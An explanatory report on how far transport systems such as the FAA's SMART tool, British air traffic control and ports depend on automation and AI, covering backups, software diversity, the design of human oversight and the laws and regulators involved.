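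Transport workers have bargaining power when the system can't run without them. In October 2024 about 45,000 American dockworkers went on strike for three days, partly over automation, and their eventual contract restricted it. A terminal that could run with a tenth of the staff would have been harder to shut. But dockworkers' bargaining power is different from public influence, and the strike went against the interests of many shoppers and importers.

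A second premise is that people can keep formal authority after losing real influence. Local staff can refuse SMART's recommendations, but that right means little if they can't check the forecasts and so accept almost every recommendation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that disempowerment becomes permanent only if people also lose any realistic means of restoring their influence. American traffic managers worked without SMART until September 2026, so they are nowhere near that point.

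The FAA extended SMART nationwide after lawmakers had asked it to suspend the rollout. This may show that the public has little influence over the tool, but it was officials who overrode the request, and Congress can still change the law or the agency's budget.

The theory also depends on continued adoption. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Even when the technology keeps improving, companies sometimes abandon particular systems, as Amazon did with its warehouse robot Blue Jay.

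*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a related pathway, in which many small disruptions weaken society's resilience until one critical event causes a catastrophe. In transport, disruptions that people noticed have often had the opposite effect. Firms rebuilt their stocks after the pandemic, and NATS improved its communication after its 2023 disruption. Changes that disrupt nothing, such as the retirement of the last planner who knew how to run a yard on paper, may be more dangerous.

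The example of transport suggests that the theory needs separate evidence for its final step, from relying on a system to being unable to take back control of it. Transport alone can't refute a theory about the whole economy, however.

### Is this any different from relying on electricity?

There is a good case that this dependence is ordinary and that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Few people understand the power grid or could replace it, yet hardly anyone thinks society should give it up.

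Air travel has become much safer while its software has become more complicated. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings on commercial flights between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. *Flight Safety Foundation warns of rising risk in mixed-use airspace* (2026) lists 12 fatal airliner accidents in 2025, which killed more than 400 passengers and crew. Better engines, training and radar contributed to the long-term improvement, as did conventional software such as collision warnings, but machine learning has contributed very little so far.

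The service is also reliable on most days. In April 2026 NATS handled 210,505 flights, and air traffic control delayed only about 2.2% of them, by ten minutes on average, according to Airport Industry-News' *UK air traffic punctuality remains high as flight volumes increase* (2026). That averages 13 seconds across all flights. The cost of failures is also modest for a system that lets so many aircraft fly. September's failure cost £33 million, or about £13 for each of the 2.5 million flights NATS handles in a year, and the 2023 failure works out at £30 to £40 a flight.

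Averages hide who pays, however. Most passengers in those years lost nothing, while some of those stranded in 2023 suffered badly.

In Ortiz's model, leaner stocks of goods raise welfare by 0.38%, roughly equivalent to households consuming 0.38% more every year. If a severe disruption reduced their consumption by an extra 4% for one year, it would take between ten and eleven years of these gains to make up the loss. Leaner stocks would therefore leave households better off as long as such disruptions were rarer than that.

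Dependence on these systems differs from dependence on electricity in some respects. A hospital can replace mains power with a generator from any manufacturer, but a port can't replace its terminal operating system with another company's without the records of where its containers are. A power cut is also obvious, whereas a trained model can produce bad forecasts unnoticed for weeks. Society already prepares for the grid to fail, since hospitals keep and test generators and regulators require spare capacity. The comparison with electricity is therefore a good argument for accepting dependence on these systems, but not for neglecting backups.

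### What people know and what they accept

Nearly all Americans use products with AI features, but 64% don't realise it, according to Maese's *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It*. People handle those products themselves, so they are probably even less aware of the software in ports and control centres. Half of the 1,217 British adults surveyed for NATS's *Aviation Index 2025* had never heard of the plans to modernise the country's airspace.

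The same survey found that 50% supported using AI to manage air traffic and routes. The public seems to worry more about dependence than about opacity. When asked about the disadvantages of AI in transport, 48% chose lost skills or too much reliance on technology, while 29% chose not understanding how decisions are made.

Support falls when people picture AI working alone. In the following year's survey, 76% were uncomfortable with AI managing air traffic control without human oversight, according to NATS's *Public sees aviation as vital to UK economy and global connectivity* (2026). The two results are compatible because the 2025 question did not rule out human oversight. Aviation professionals are also cautious, giving eight hypothetical uses of AI an average acceptance score of 4.4 out of 7, according to Airport Industry-News' *EASA releases research survey on AI ethics in aviation*.

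Trust in flying itself remains fairly high. An AP-NORC poll reported by Fortune (2025) found that, shortly after the collision near Washington, 64% of American adults considered air travel safe. But trust reflects how people feel about a system while it is working. None of these surveys measured how long respondents could manage without deliveries or flights, which would reveal more about their dependence.

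### When would dependence become irreversible?

A system that can't be replaced before harm begins may still be replaceable in a few years. Dependence becomes irreversible only when nobody can restore an alternative on terms society would accept.

One sign to watch is how many people can still do the work without the system. Suppose a port needs 40 people who can plan by hand, and each of them can train five others in a year. If eight remain, the port has enough after one year. If only one remains, it has six after a year, 36 after two and enough during the third. If none remain, the port has to work out the method again from old documents or from scratch. Going from eight people to one therefore adds about two years to the recovery, but losing the last one could add far more. Nagoya recovered by relying on staff who remembered the days before computers, so it may be closer to having no such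 people left than its recovery suggests.

Repeated outages would also be evidence of deepening dependence if similar faults took longer to repair each time, or if the fallback carried a smaller share of normal traffic. So would companies that wanted to restore their stocks or change supplier after a failure but couldn't. Inventories have recovered, which is evidence against deepening dependence, at least for goods.

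The clearest test of dependence is whether the people in charge can still switch a system off. If the FAA withheld SMART on some days to measure its benefits, it could also test this. If traffic managers coped as well as they did before September 2026, the agency would still have a choice about using it. If they still couldn't cope after months of retraining, the right to refuse its recommendations would no longer give them much control.

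## How can a service be built to survive the loss of its automation?

A service is more likely to survive the loss of its automation if the backup works differently from the main system and staff can run a reduced service without either. Researchers have measured how much this kind of backup helps, mostly in experiments with conventional software. The evidence for other methods comes largely from single cases, and very little of it concerns systems that use machine learning.

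### Why a second copy helps less than it seems

Suppose a system has two channels, each able to do the whole job and each with a 0.001 chance of failing on any day. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both on the same day is 0.001 × 0.001, or 0.000001, which is about once in 2,700 years.

Now suppose a tenth of failures have a common cause that disables both channels. Engineers call this fraction β (beta). If *p* is each channel's chance of failing, the chance of losing both is roughly

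β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)² = 0.0001 + 0.0000008.

The result is about a hundred times higher than before, or one double failure in 27 years. Nearly all of this rate comes from the first term, so adding a third identical channel would hardly help. Cutting β from 10% to 1% would make a double failure about nine times rarer.

Engineers may underestimate β, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it has in common with its backups. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggested values of 11% to 20% for equipment such as valves and gas detectors, where an industry handbook had used 5% to 7%.

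Those figures are for hardware failures. A second channel protects against a broken server, but if both channels run the same software on the same input, a fault triggered by that input will almost always stop both, as happened to NATS's flight planning system in 2023.

In *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand advises looking for common causes by checking what the channels have in common, such as software, maintenance staff, procedures or location. For example, a port could ask whether an intruder who reached its main system could also reach its backups.

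### Different programs, similar mistakes

One remedy is for separate teams to write different programs for the same job. A system with three programs can follow the majority, while a system with two can detect a disagreement and switch to a safe state. Sweden's railways used two such programs for signalling around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared their answers with those of a trusted program.

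Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently, and eight failed together on two of those cases.

The shared faults involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

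The programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and the programmers were students. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, thought the task might be close to a worst case, because its logic hides errors on most inputs, and the inputs that expose errors tend to expose them in several programs at once.

Programs that share some faults can still be worth combining. Bishop reports that in a NASA experiment, groups of three voting programs failed on average about a quarter as often as single programs. In a later flight-control experiment with better-tested programs, the improvement was about thirteenfold.

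The method is rare because three independent versions cost about three times as much as one. *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) therefore repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers, though the agents wrote conventional software. Two or more of the 48 accepted programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

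Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million cases. If the programs had failed independently, it would have been below one. However, about two-thirds of the possible groups of three never failed, so the choice of programs matters a great deal.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the success rate from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote every version, the gain was under 30% of what independence would have allowed. A backup written by AI should therefore come from a different model than the main program.

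Voting between versions of a program can't correct a mistake in the specification, because every version will contain it. Bishop suggests that a backup that does the job in a different way may be better. If a warehouse's forecasting model fails, for example, the warehouse could repeat last week's order, although wrong sales records would cause errors in both methods.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish the independence of software channels at the reliability life-critical software needs. To show with 95% confidence that two channels fail together less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to test them for about three billion hours without a joint failure, which would take about 340,000 years with one pair of channels.

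### Setting aside one bad input

After the 2023 failure, NATS added filters to catch the combination of waypoints that had stopped its program. According to the Civil Aviation Authority review, its engineers could do this without the manufacturer's help. The filters protect against a repeat of that failure but not against a different kind of bad flight plan.

A more general solution is to set aside any plan the program can't process, alert staff and continue with the rest. The manufacturer objected that the program couldn't determine whether one plan was at fault or many, but counting the rejected plans would help. Staff could enter a few by hand, but if the program suddenly rejected 50 in a minute, stopping it would be safer.

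A trained model usually gives an answer for any input in the right format, however strange, so its designers have to add a check for unusual inputs. For example, the system can compare each input with the range in the training data and send unusual ones to a person or a simple rule.

### Slowing down before stopping

The FAA's contingency plans have three levels for a control facility in trouble, called ATC Alert, ATC Limited and ATC Zero. ATC Zero is the only level at which the facility cannot provide its services safely. NATS also reduced traffic in steps in 2023.

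Keeping part of a service running also shortens the recovery. Suppose a port normally moves 100 containers an hour and loses its main system for six hours. If it stops completely, it has a backlog of 600 containers. If it can then move ten extra containers an hour, it needs 60 hours to catch up. If it instead keeps working at 60% of its normal rate during the outage, the backlog is 240 containers and it catches up in 24 hours.

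Staff have to know when the service is running in a reduced mode. The crew of the *Marco Polo* didn't realise that their chart was only estimating the ferry's position.

### Limiting and testing a new model

An operator can limit how much a model's recommendations can affect. Anthropic's shop agent couldn't pay suppliers without a person's approval, and the first version of SMART covered only traffic at 24,000 feet and above. Conventional software can also test each recommendation before anyone acts on it, as the experimental air traffic program Mallard does with its own plans.

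A limit can be too strict. In the earlier example of an overloaded sector, sending 12 flights on ten-minute detours caused 2 aircraft-hours of delay, compared with 9.6 if they all queued. If a rule allowed only six detours, the total would be 4.9 aircraft-hours. The rule would prevent one aircraft-hour of delay when the forecast was a false alarm but add 2.9 when it was right, so it would reduce delay overall only if more than about three-quarters of such forecasts were false alarms. A limit like this should be high enough to allow ordinary recommendations and stop only extreme ones.

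Before putting a new model into service, the operator can run it alongside the old one and examine every difference between their outputs. Software engineers similarly run several versions of a program on the same test data and compare the results. In one experiment Bishop describes, this method found 31 of 33 known faults. In another, it found only 123 of 270, partly because the testers relied on a majority vote and missed faults that most versions shared.

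*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) reports that new air traffic control software often has to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident. Such a trial is likely to catch common errors but miss rare ones. A four-week trial on normal traffic would have about a 1.5% chance of finding a fault that appears once every five years, like the one that stopped NATS's program. Testers would do better to invent difficult flight plans, including ones with duplicate waypoints, and run them through both the old and new software.

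A trial without consequences also can't show how people will react to the model. To find out, an operator can first introduce the model in a few places, as the FAA did with SMART.

Staged rollout works best when a fault doesn't spread. If CrowdStrike had first sent its 2024 update to 1% of the affected machines and waited two hours, the update might have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. But when L3Harris replaced the FAA's routers one site at a time, a fault at one small site still disrupted much of the country. Staged rollout also leaves some machines exposed for longer when an update fixes a security flaw that attackers are already using.

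### Practising without the system

Britain's aviation industry held its first joint exercise for a major disruption in February 2025 and plans to hold one every year, according to the CAA's *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL’s August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025). The CAA also says NATS's response to an incident in July 2025 prevented disruption on the scale of 2023. That is encouraging, but the two failures differed, so comparing them doesn't show how much the exercise helped.

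A joint exercise tests communication and decisions more than manual skill. To keep manual skills in practice, a port could turn off its planning software for four hours every month. If the port normally moves 1,000 containers a day and staff can handle 40% of that rate by hand, each session delays about 100 containers. With 10% spare capacity, the port catches up within a day. Each session also shows whether staff can still work at 40% of the normal rate. Starting with one part of the yard would limit the delay if they turn out to be much slower.

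### Records that outsiders can use

Missing records have made several failures harder to explain, including those at Nagoya and NATS and the American outage of November 2026.

In their air traffic example, Gaube and colleagues recommend logs that nobody can alter and tools for replaying an incident. They also want a record of the steps behind a prediction, such as the wind estimates, so that experts can trace the cause if it was wrong.

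For a learned system, the operator should also keep the exact version of the model and the data it received. Investigators could then run the model again, change one input and see whether the recommendation changes. This could show whether a wrong weather report caused a bad route, though it wouldn't fully explain the model. An independent body should hold a copy of these records, since the operator may have a reason to withhold them and an attacker may destroy the originals.

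### What does a human reviewer need?

Organisations often respond to doubts about AI by having a person approve what it does. Gaube and colleagues treat this oversight as something to be designed. In their framework, reviewers must have the right information, notice what matters in it and interpret it correctly. They must also be able to intervene, and a workable intervention must exist.

In the air traffic example, the controller can accept or reject a recommendation, change it, check it with a pilot or supervisor, turn off the faulty function or ask for technical help. Engineers look for patterns in errors over weeks or months, while compliance staff check that everyone follows the rules and can demand changes.

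**Time** is the easiest requirement to measure. Suppose a traffic manager receives 60 recommendations an hour and needs three minutes to check each one properly. The manager can check 20 and has to approve or refuse the other 40 without a proper check. If a proper check catches 80% of bad recommendations and the manager approves all 40 of the others, the manager catches only about 27% of the bad ones. Software could help by listing first the recommendations that affect the most flights.

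Information and skill depend on each other. A list of the flights expected in a sector is useful to a manager who could have planned the reroute without SMART, but someone who has only ever approved the software's plans may not see what is wrong with a faulty plan.

Staff who have the authority to refuse an automated recommendation also need a realistic alternative. That authority is of little use if refusing leaves a sector overloaded and there is no time to make another plan. Managers can also weaken it by rewarding staff for approving recommendations quickly.

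Adding reviewers helps less if they rely on each other. Three groups of staff handle each SMART recommendation. If each group independently catches half of the bad recommendations, together they catch 87.5%, but they catch only 50% if the second and third groups assume the first has checked. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a similar risk that each of two reviewers would leave the responsibility to the other.

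A high approval rate doesn't prove that approval has become a formality. If 20 of 1,000 recommendations are bad, a careful reviewer might reject 16 of them along with ten good ones, approving 97.4% overall. Someone who rejected 26 at random would have the same approval rate but catch only about one of the 40 bad recommendations in every two such batches. A better test of whether reviewers are checking carefully is to put known bad recommendations into a simulator exercise and count how many they catch.

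The framework has had little testing. Its designers applied it to four fields and found that it exposed unclear responsibilities, but they didn't measure whether it prevented harm. They also say that people can almost always oversee the system in air traffic control. That seems too optimistic for a tool like SMART, whose reviewers can't redo its forecasts.

### Who pays for spare capacity?

The organisation that pays for a backup often receives only part of the benefit. Airlines bore about £65 million of the cost of the 2023 British air traffic control failure. If such a failure happened every five years, preventing it would be worth £13 million a year to the airlines but £15 million to £20 million to everyone. A measure that prevented it for £14 million a year, or less than £6 per flight, would be worthwhile for society, but the airlines would lose money if they paid for it through their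 charges.

The CAA plans to decide in 2028 how strongly NATS's charges should reward resilience. Some improvements, such as calling the manufacturer sooner, cost very little, so NATS can make them before then.

Sharing spare staff also reduces the cost. Suppose ten ports each lose their software on 1% of days, independently of each other, and share one emergency team. On more than 95% of the days when any port needs the team, only one does. That advantage disappears if the ports share a software supplier, because a single fault can then affect all ten at once.

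Accepting an occasional outage is better than paying for a backup when stopping is safe, customers can wait and money can compensate for the delay. Few people would want to pay for a second warehouse system to keep household goods from arriving a day late. An expensive backup for SMART would also be poor value while traffic managers can still work without it.

Spare stock is most valuable for urgent medicines, because money can't always make up for a missed delivery. A wholesaler with 1,000 products, 20 of them urgent medicines, could keep an extra week's supply of just those 20. If all the products cost about the same to hold, this would cost about 2% as much as keeping an extra week's supply of everything.

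## What do laws and regulators require?

Regulators generally require more proof for software that controls aircraft or ships than for software that only gives advice. Most rules written for machine-learning systems in transport are still proposals or take effect no earlier than late 2027. Laws on outages are further along and apply whether or not AI is involved, but they mainly cover interruptions to service rather than incorrect forecasts.

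### Every line needs a reason

To show that aviation software is safe, engineers usually start with written requirements. They divide each requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can write code for each, then test the code against the requirements. The main standards are DO-178C for software on aircraft and DO-278A for software on the ground.

Engineers have to trace the links in both directions. They must justify or remove any code that doesn't match a requirement, since it might do something nobody asked for, and if a requirement has no code, something is missing. This check can catch mistakes like the one in Britain's flight planning program, whose manufacturer overlooked the instructions for duplicate waypoints.

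For the most critical software, engineers must also show that their tests ran every part of the code. This proves very little about a neural network, a common kind of learned system, because its code repeatedly multiplies numbers by values set in training and adds up the results. A single test can run every line, whatever the network has learned. Engineers also can't point to a requirement that explains why one of the network's million values is 0.31 rather than 0.29.

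EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, accepts in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators (2026) that requirements may not fully describe how machine-learning systems behave. It wants developers to supply evidence about the training data and the learning process as well, an approach it calls learning assurance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same idea.

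Developers first define the conditions in which the system will work, such as the types of traffic and weather. They collect data that cover those conditions, train the model and test it on data not used in training. They test it again on the computers that will run it, because converting the model to run on them can change its outputs. After the system enters service, the operator watches for declining performance.

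The data matter because a good average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a traffic model is tested on 10,000 hours, 200 of them stormy, and its overall accuracy is 98%. Of its 200 errors, 100 could fall in the stormy hours, when planners need the model most. Its accuracy in storms would then be 50%.

### Four levels of AI in aviation

EASA sorts AI by how much it leaves to people:

| Level | What the AI does | Possible example |
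|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | A program that sorts old safety reports |
| 1 | Helps a person understand or decide | A tool that recommends a new route |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | A program that separates aircraft while a controller watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | A program that runs a sector alone |

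None of this is yet a complete set of binding rules. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, a second proposal was due in 2026 to apply them to each area of aviation. EASA lists the regulations on air traffic services, ground equipment and controllers' licences among those affected. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that in September 2026 the agency was still moving towards requirements for each area.

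The agency also published a draft of its final guidance paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3, and EASA says it also covers reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. Rule-based air traffic programs such as Mallard might therefore come under EASA's AI guidance even though they don't learn from data.

The American equivalent is at an earlier stage. The FAA published the first version of its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. It is a plan for developing methods and creates no new duties. It recommends starting with low-risk uses and distinguishes between "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. Engineers can test and approve a fixed version of a model, but if the model then changes, the test results no longer apply to the version in use.

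### Does a tool that only advises need the same tests?

A flow management tool that only advises must still be tested, though it doesn't have to pass the same tests as one that controls aircraft. EU Regulation 2023/1768 requires an EASA certificate for equipment that controllers use to separate aircraft or talk to pilots. For flow management equipment, a statement of compliance from the air traffic service that installs it is generally enough. EASA's *NPA 2025-06* (2025) proposes updated guidance for this approval system, based on early experience.

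Under EASA's proposed approach, an AI tool may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies every output. If staff rely on an output in safety-related work without such a check, EASA wants testing that matches the risk.

By that standard, calling a tool "advisory" settles little. A planner can verify that a recommended route avoids a closed runway, but can't verify the forecast behind it. Flow management also keeps traffic at a level controllers can handle, so a bad forecast can affect safety even if the tool never sends an instruction to a pilot.

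EASA's approach doesn't bind the FAA, which both runs American air traffic control and oversees its safety through a separate office. The FAA's rules require staff to analyse the hazards of a significant change before making it. A White House memo of April 2025, M-25-21, also told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it. A tool generally counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect safety or people's rights. If staff accept nearly all of a tool's recommendations, an agency would find it hard to argue that the tool falls outside that definition.

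### The request to audit SMART

On 13 October 2026, most Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine SMART, the FAA's flow management tool. They said frontline staff apparently had "little to no input" into its development and had received limited training, Ortutay and Funk reported. They wanted the GAO to investigate how the FAA managed the safety risks, which measurements it used to judge the tool, and how it planned the rollout (Wilkinson, 2026, *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*).

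Lawmakers made the request to suspend SMART in a separate letter, which asked for an answer by 19 October (Shepardson, 2026, *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*). Representative Don Beyer, one of the letter's leaders, had called for a suspension on the day of the launch. A conversation with FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford then eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*), but he still asked for independently verified tests and feedback from controllers.

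Officials have mostly replied by describing the tool's role. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said a human would always manage the airspace and has called SMART essentially "dumb AI". Bedford expected it to be "transformational", according to The Jerusalem Post's *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool*. After the November ground stop, the FAA said SMART doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

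These replies explain who makes the decisions, but not how often SMART's forecasts are wrong or whether staff notice the errors. They also don't address the complaint about training, which matters more if people are the main safeguard.

On 24 November, two weeks after the FAA extended SMART nationwide, 24 House Democrats wrote again. They asked which data the FAA had used to validate the tool and what would keep air traffic control working if SMART failed. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) says they also asked about reports that the agency had retaliated against employees who questioned the pace of the rollout. They set a deadline of 30 November. The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool* reported that the FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would answer the lawmakers directly.

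Neither that answer nor a GAO decision on the audit appears to have become public by early December, and SMART remains in use. An audit could reveal test results, but the GAO can only recommend changes. Congress would have to pass a law or restrict funding to force the FAA to stop using SMART.

### A captain on shore

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is introducing rules for autonomous ships gradually. In 2025, its safety committee planned to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026, followed by a period of gathering experience. It planned to adopt a mandatory code by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032.

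The voluntary code covers cargo ships that people control remotely as well as those that steer themselves, with or without a crew. Drafts require designers to define the conditions in which each ship can operate safely, and a "fallback state" that it enters if it can't stay within them. A ship that loses its link to shore might slow down, hold its position or anchor, depending on the water and the traffic.

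Every ship would still have a human master. IMO working groups agreed that the master could be on shore, depending on the technology and on whether anyone is aboard, but must have the means to intervene. Masters could hand over to each other during a voyage, as long as only one is responsible at any time.

A master on shore could in principle look after several ships, but more than one might need the master's full attention at the same time. Suppose each ship needs it in 2% of hours, independently of the others. With three ships, two or more would need it in the same hour about once every 35 days, and with ten ships, about once every two and a half days. The true rate would probably be higher, because storms and satellite interference affect neighbouring ships together.

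Until a mandatory code takes effect, approval depends mainly on the country where the ship is registered and the countries whose waters it enters. Existing collision and safety rules still apply.

### The EU AI Act treats neighbours differently

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Providers of these systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. In 2026 the EU postponed these duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which the European Parliament adopted in June. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for uses that the Act lists directly, and on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Some other changes apply from 2 December 2026, according to THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026).

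**Road traffic** is on the Act's own list of high-risk areas. A learned system that serves as a safety component in managing traffic, for example by preventing signals from showing green in conflicting directions, will have to meet the high-risk requirements directly. A navigation app that suggests a faster route probably won't have to.

The Act affects aviation indirectly. EU lawmakers must take its requirements into account when they write aviation rules, including those for air traffic management, and EASA drew up its proposed specifications for this purpose. The Act treats marine equipment similarly, but the EU marine equipment directive covers specified equipment carried on ships, so it doesn't apply to berth-planning software on shore. It may not apply to an optional steering program either, if no international convention requires ships to carry one.

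The rules have no separate category for ports. Driverless vehicles and automated cranes count as machinery. A model that predicts how long a container will stay is generally not high-risk, even if the whole terminal relies on it.

The same division exists in warehouses. The Digital Omnibus took machinery out of the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules, and the European Commission has until August 2028 to put equivalent safeguards into machinery law. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) gives the example of a forklift whose AI-controlled brake fails to recognise a person and keeps no record that would explain why. In the meantime, general machinery law still covers the forklift, but the specific duties on data and records are missing.

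Software that manages workers is on the Act's high-risk list. A program that scores warehouse pickers or assigns tasks according to their behaviour will have to comply with the high-risk rules from December 2027, but one that only picks the shortest route for a van will not. The Act therefore protects workers from unfair scores more than it protects customers from unreliable delivery systems. This makes sense for a law about safety and rights, but it leaves society's dependence on these systems largely to other laws.

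### Laws about outages

The EU's NIS2 directive is the most important of those laws. It covers airlines, airports, air traffic control, shipping companies, ports and road traffic operators. It also covers postal and courier firms, which are supervised less strictly. It generally exempts small firms. The others must manage risks from their suppliers, keep backups and plan how to keep operating during a crisis. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later.

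These duties cover accidental failures as well as attacks, so a bug like the one that stopped Britain's flight planning system in 2023 could count as a significant incident. The 24-hour deadline is for informing officials, but airlines needed a warning within minutes, before they boarded more passengers.

A companion law, the critical entities directive, deals with other hazards, such as floods and sabotage. National governments had until 17 July 2026 to identify the organisations it covers. Once notified, an organisation has about ten months before the main duties apply, so many will be preparing well into 2027.

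The rules elsewhere are less uniform:

- In the United States, a Coast Guard regulation in force since July 2025 requires American-flagged ships and many port facilities to report cyber incidents. They have until July 2027 to submit cybersecurity plans. A broader law from 2022 provides for reports within 72 hours across critical infrastructure, but it needed a detailed regulation, which the government had postponed to May 2026.
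- Britain's 2018 network security regulations cover large transport operators and set a 72-hour deadline. A bill introduced in November 2025 was designed to bring in more technology suppliers and require a first notice within 24 hours. Air traffic services must also keep contingency plans, under a rule Britain inherited from the EU.
- Japan added ports to its list of critical infrastructure after the Nagoya attack. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, includes the operation of major transport systems among its "high-impact" uses, so it may reach port and air traffic software more directly than the EU's AI Act.

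### Who must do what?

The table shows the main duties in simplified form. "From 2027" means from 2 December 2027.

| Operator | Test before use | Report failures | Keep a fallback | Tell the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU air traffic services | Yes, most strictly for equipment that separates aircraft | Yes, within 24 hours if significant | Yes, contingency plans | No general duty |
| FAA | Yes, under its own safety rules | Yes, to other federal bodies | Yes, contingency plans | Yearly list of AI uses, with few details |
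| Autonomous cargo ships | Yes, as the country of registration requires | Yes, for accidents | Expected by the voluntary code | No general duty |
| EU ports | Machinery yes, planning software generally no | Yes, within 24 hours if significant | Yes, continuity plans and backups | Affected customers, where appropriate |
| EU road traffic operators | From 2027 for AI safety components | Yes, within 24 hours if significant | Yes, continuity plans and backups | No, the AI register for this sector isn't public |
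| EU warehouses and couriers | Machinery yes, AI that manages workers from 2027 | Larger couriers yes, many warehouses no | Larger couriers yes, many warehouses no | Workers, from 2027 for high-risk AI |

The largest gap in the rules is probably in how well the fallback has to work. An operator can satisfy a rule with a written plan without showing how much work its staff could do by hand. A port that can move 40% of its containers without its main system and one that can move 2% may both have plans that look complete. Regulators could ask each port to measure that share in a yearly exercise and report it.

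Reporting rules also depend on somebody noticing a failure. In the earlier example, where the forecast was five lamps a day too low, the warehouse never stops, so nothing triggers a report. To catch the error, an operator would have to compare forecasts with results regularly. The AI Act will require this in some form for high-risk systems, but not for ordinary stock forecasting.

Shared suppliers are another weak point. EU financial supervisors can designate technology companies as critical to banks and inspect them directly, but transport has no equivalent. NIS2 covers cloud and managed IT providers and requires operators to check their suppliers, but a port can't tell how many others would need the same engineers on the same day if a shared supplier failed.

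### The case against more duties

Companies can reasonably object that they already report the same incident several times. A ransomware attack that exposes personal data may require one notice under NIS2 and another under data protection law, while the staff who know most about the attack are trying to restore service. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single place to submit such reports, which would reduce the burden on companies while still giving regulators the information.

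Some critics think the existing rules go too far. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Digital Omnibus mainly postponed the problem. Delaying new systems can also harm safety if it keeps worse equipment in use. EASA says some AI uses reduce risks in ways conventional methods can't.

Modernisation of American air traffic control has been slow. Representative Troy Nehls said at a hearing on 1 December that less than 20% of NextGen, a programme launched in 2003, had been deployed (Skinner, 2026, *FAA Upgrade Called ‘Absolute Failure’ During Nationwide Ground Stop Hearing*). His figure doesn't show that safety testing caused the delay, but it is a reason for caution about adding steps to a process that already takes decades.

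According to FAA figures, SMART saved 30 hours of flying in its first fifty days, or 0.6 hours a day. Finishing the planned 90-day evaluation before expanding SMART nationwide would have taken another 40 days. If the expansion doubled the daily saving, waiting would have meant 24 more hours of flying. If it raised the saving tenfold, waiting would have meant 216 more hours. One bad plan that delayed 500 flights by half an hour would cause 250 hours of delay. Waiting was therefore worthwhile if the evaluation's chance of preventing such a plan was at least about one in ten with a doubled saving, or almost nine in ten with a tenfold saving.

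The industry's argument is strongest against duties that ignore such differences. Testing a lamp forecast as thoroughly as a program that separates aircraft would waste money, and publishing every detail of a port's backups could help attackers. The argument is much weaker against a yearly test of the fallback, because the operator needs the result anyway and can give the regulator the details in confidence.
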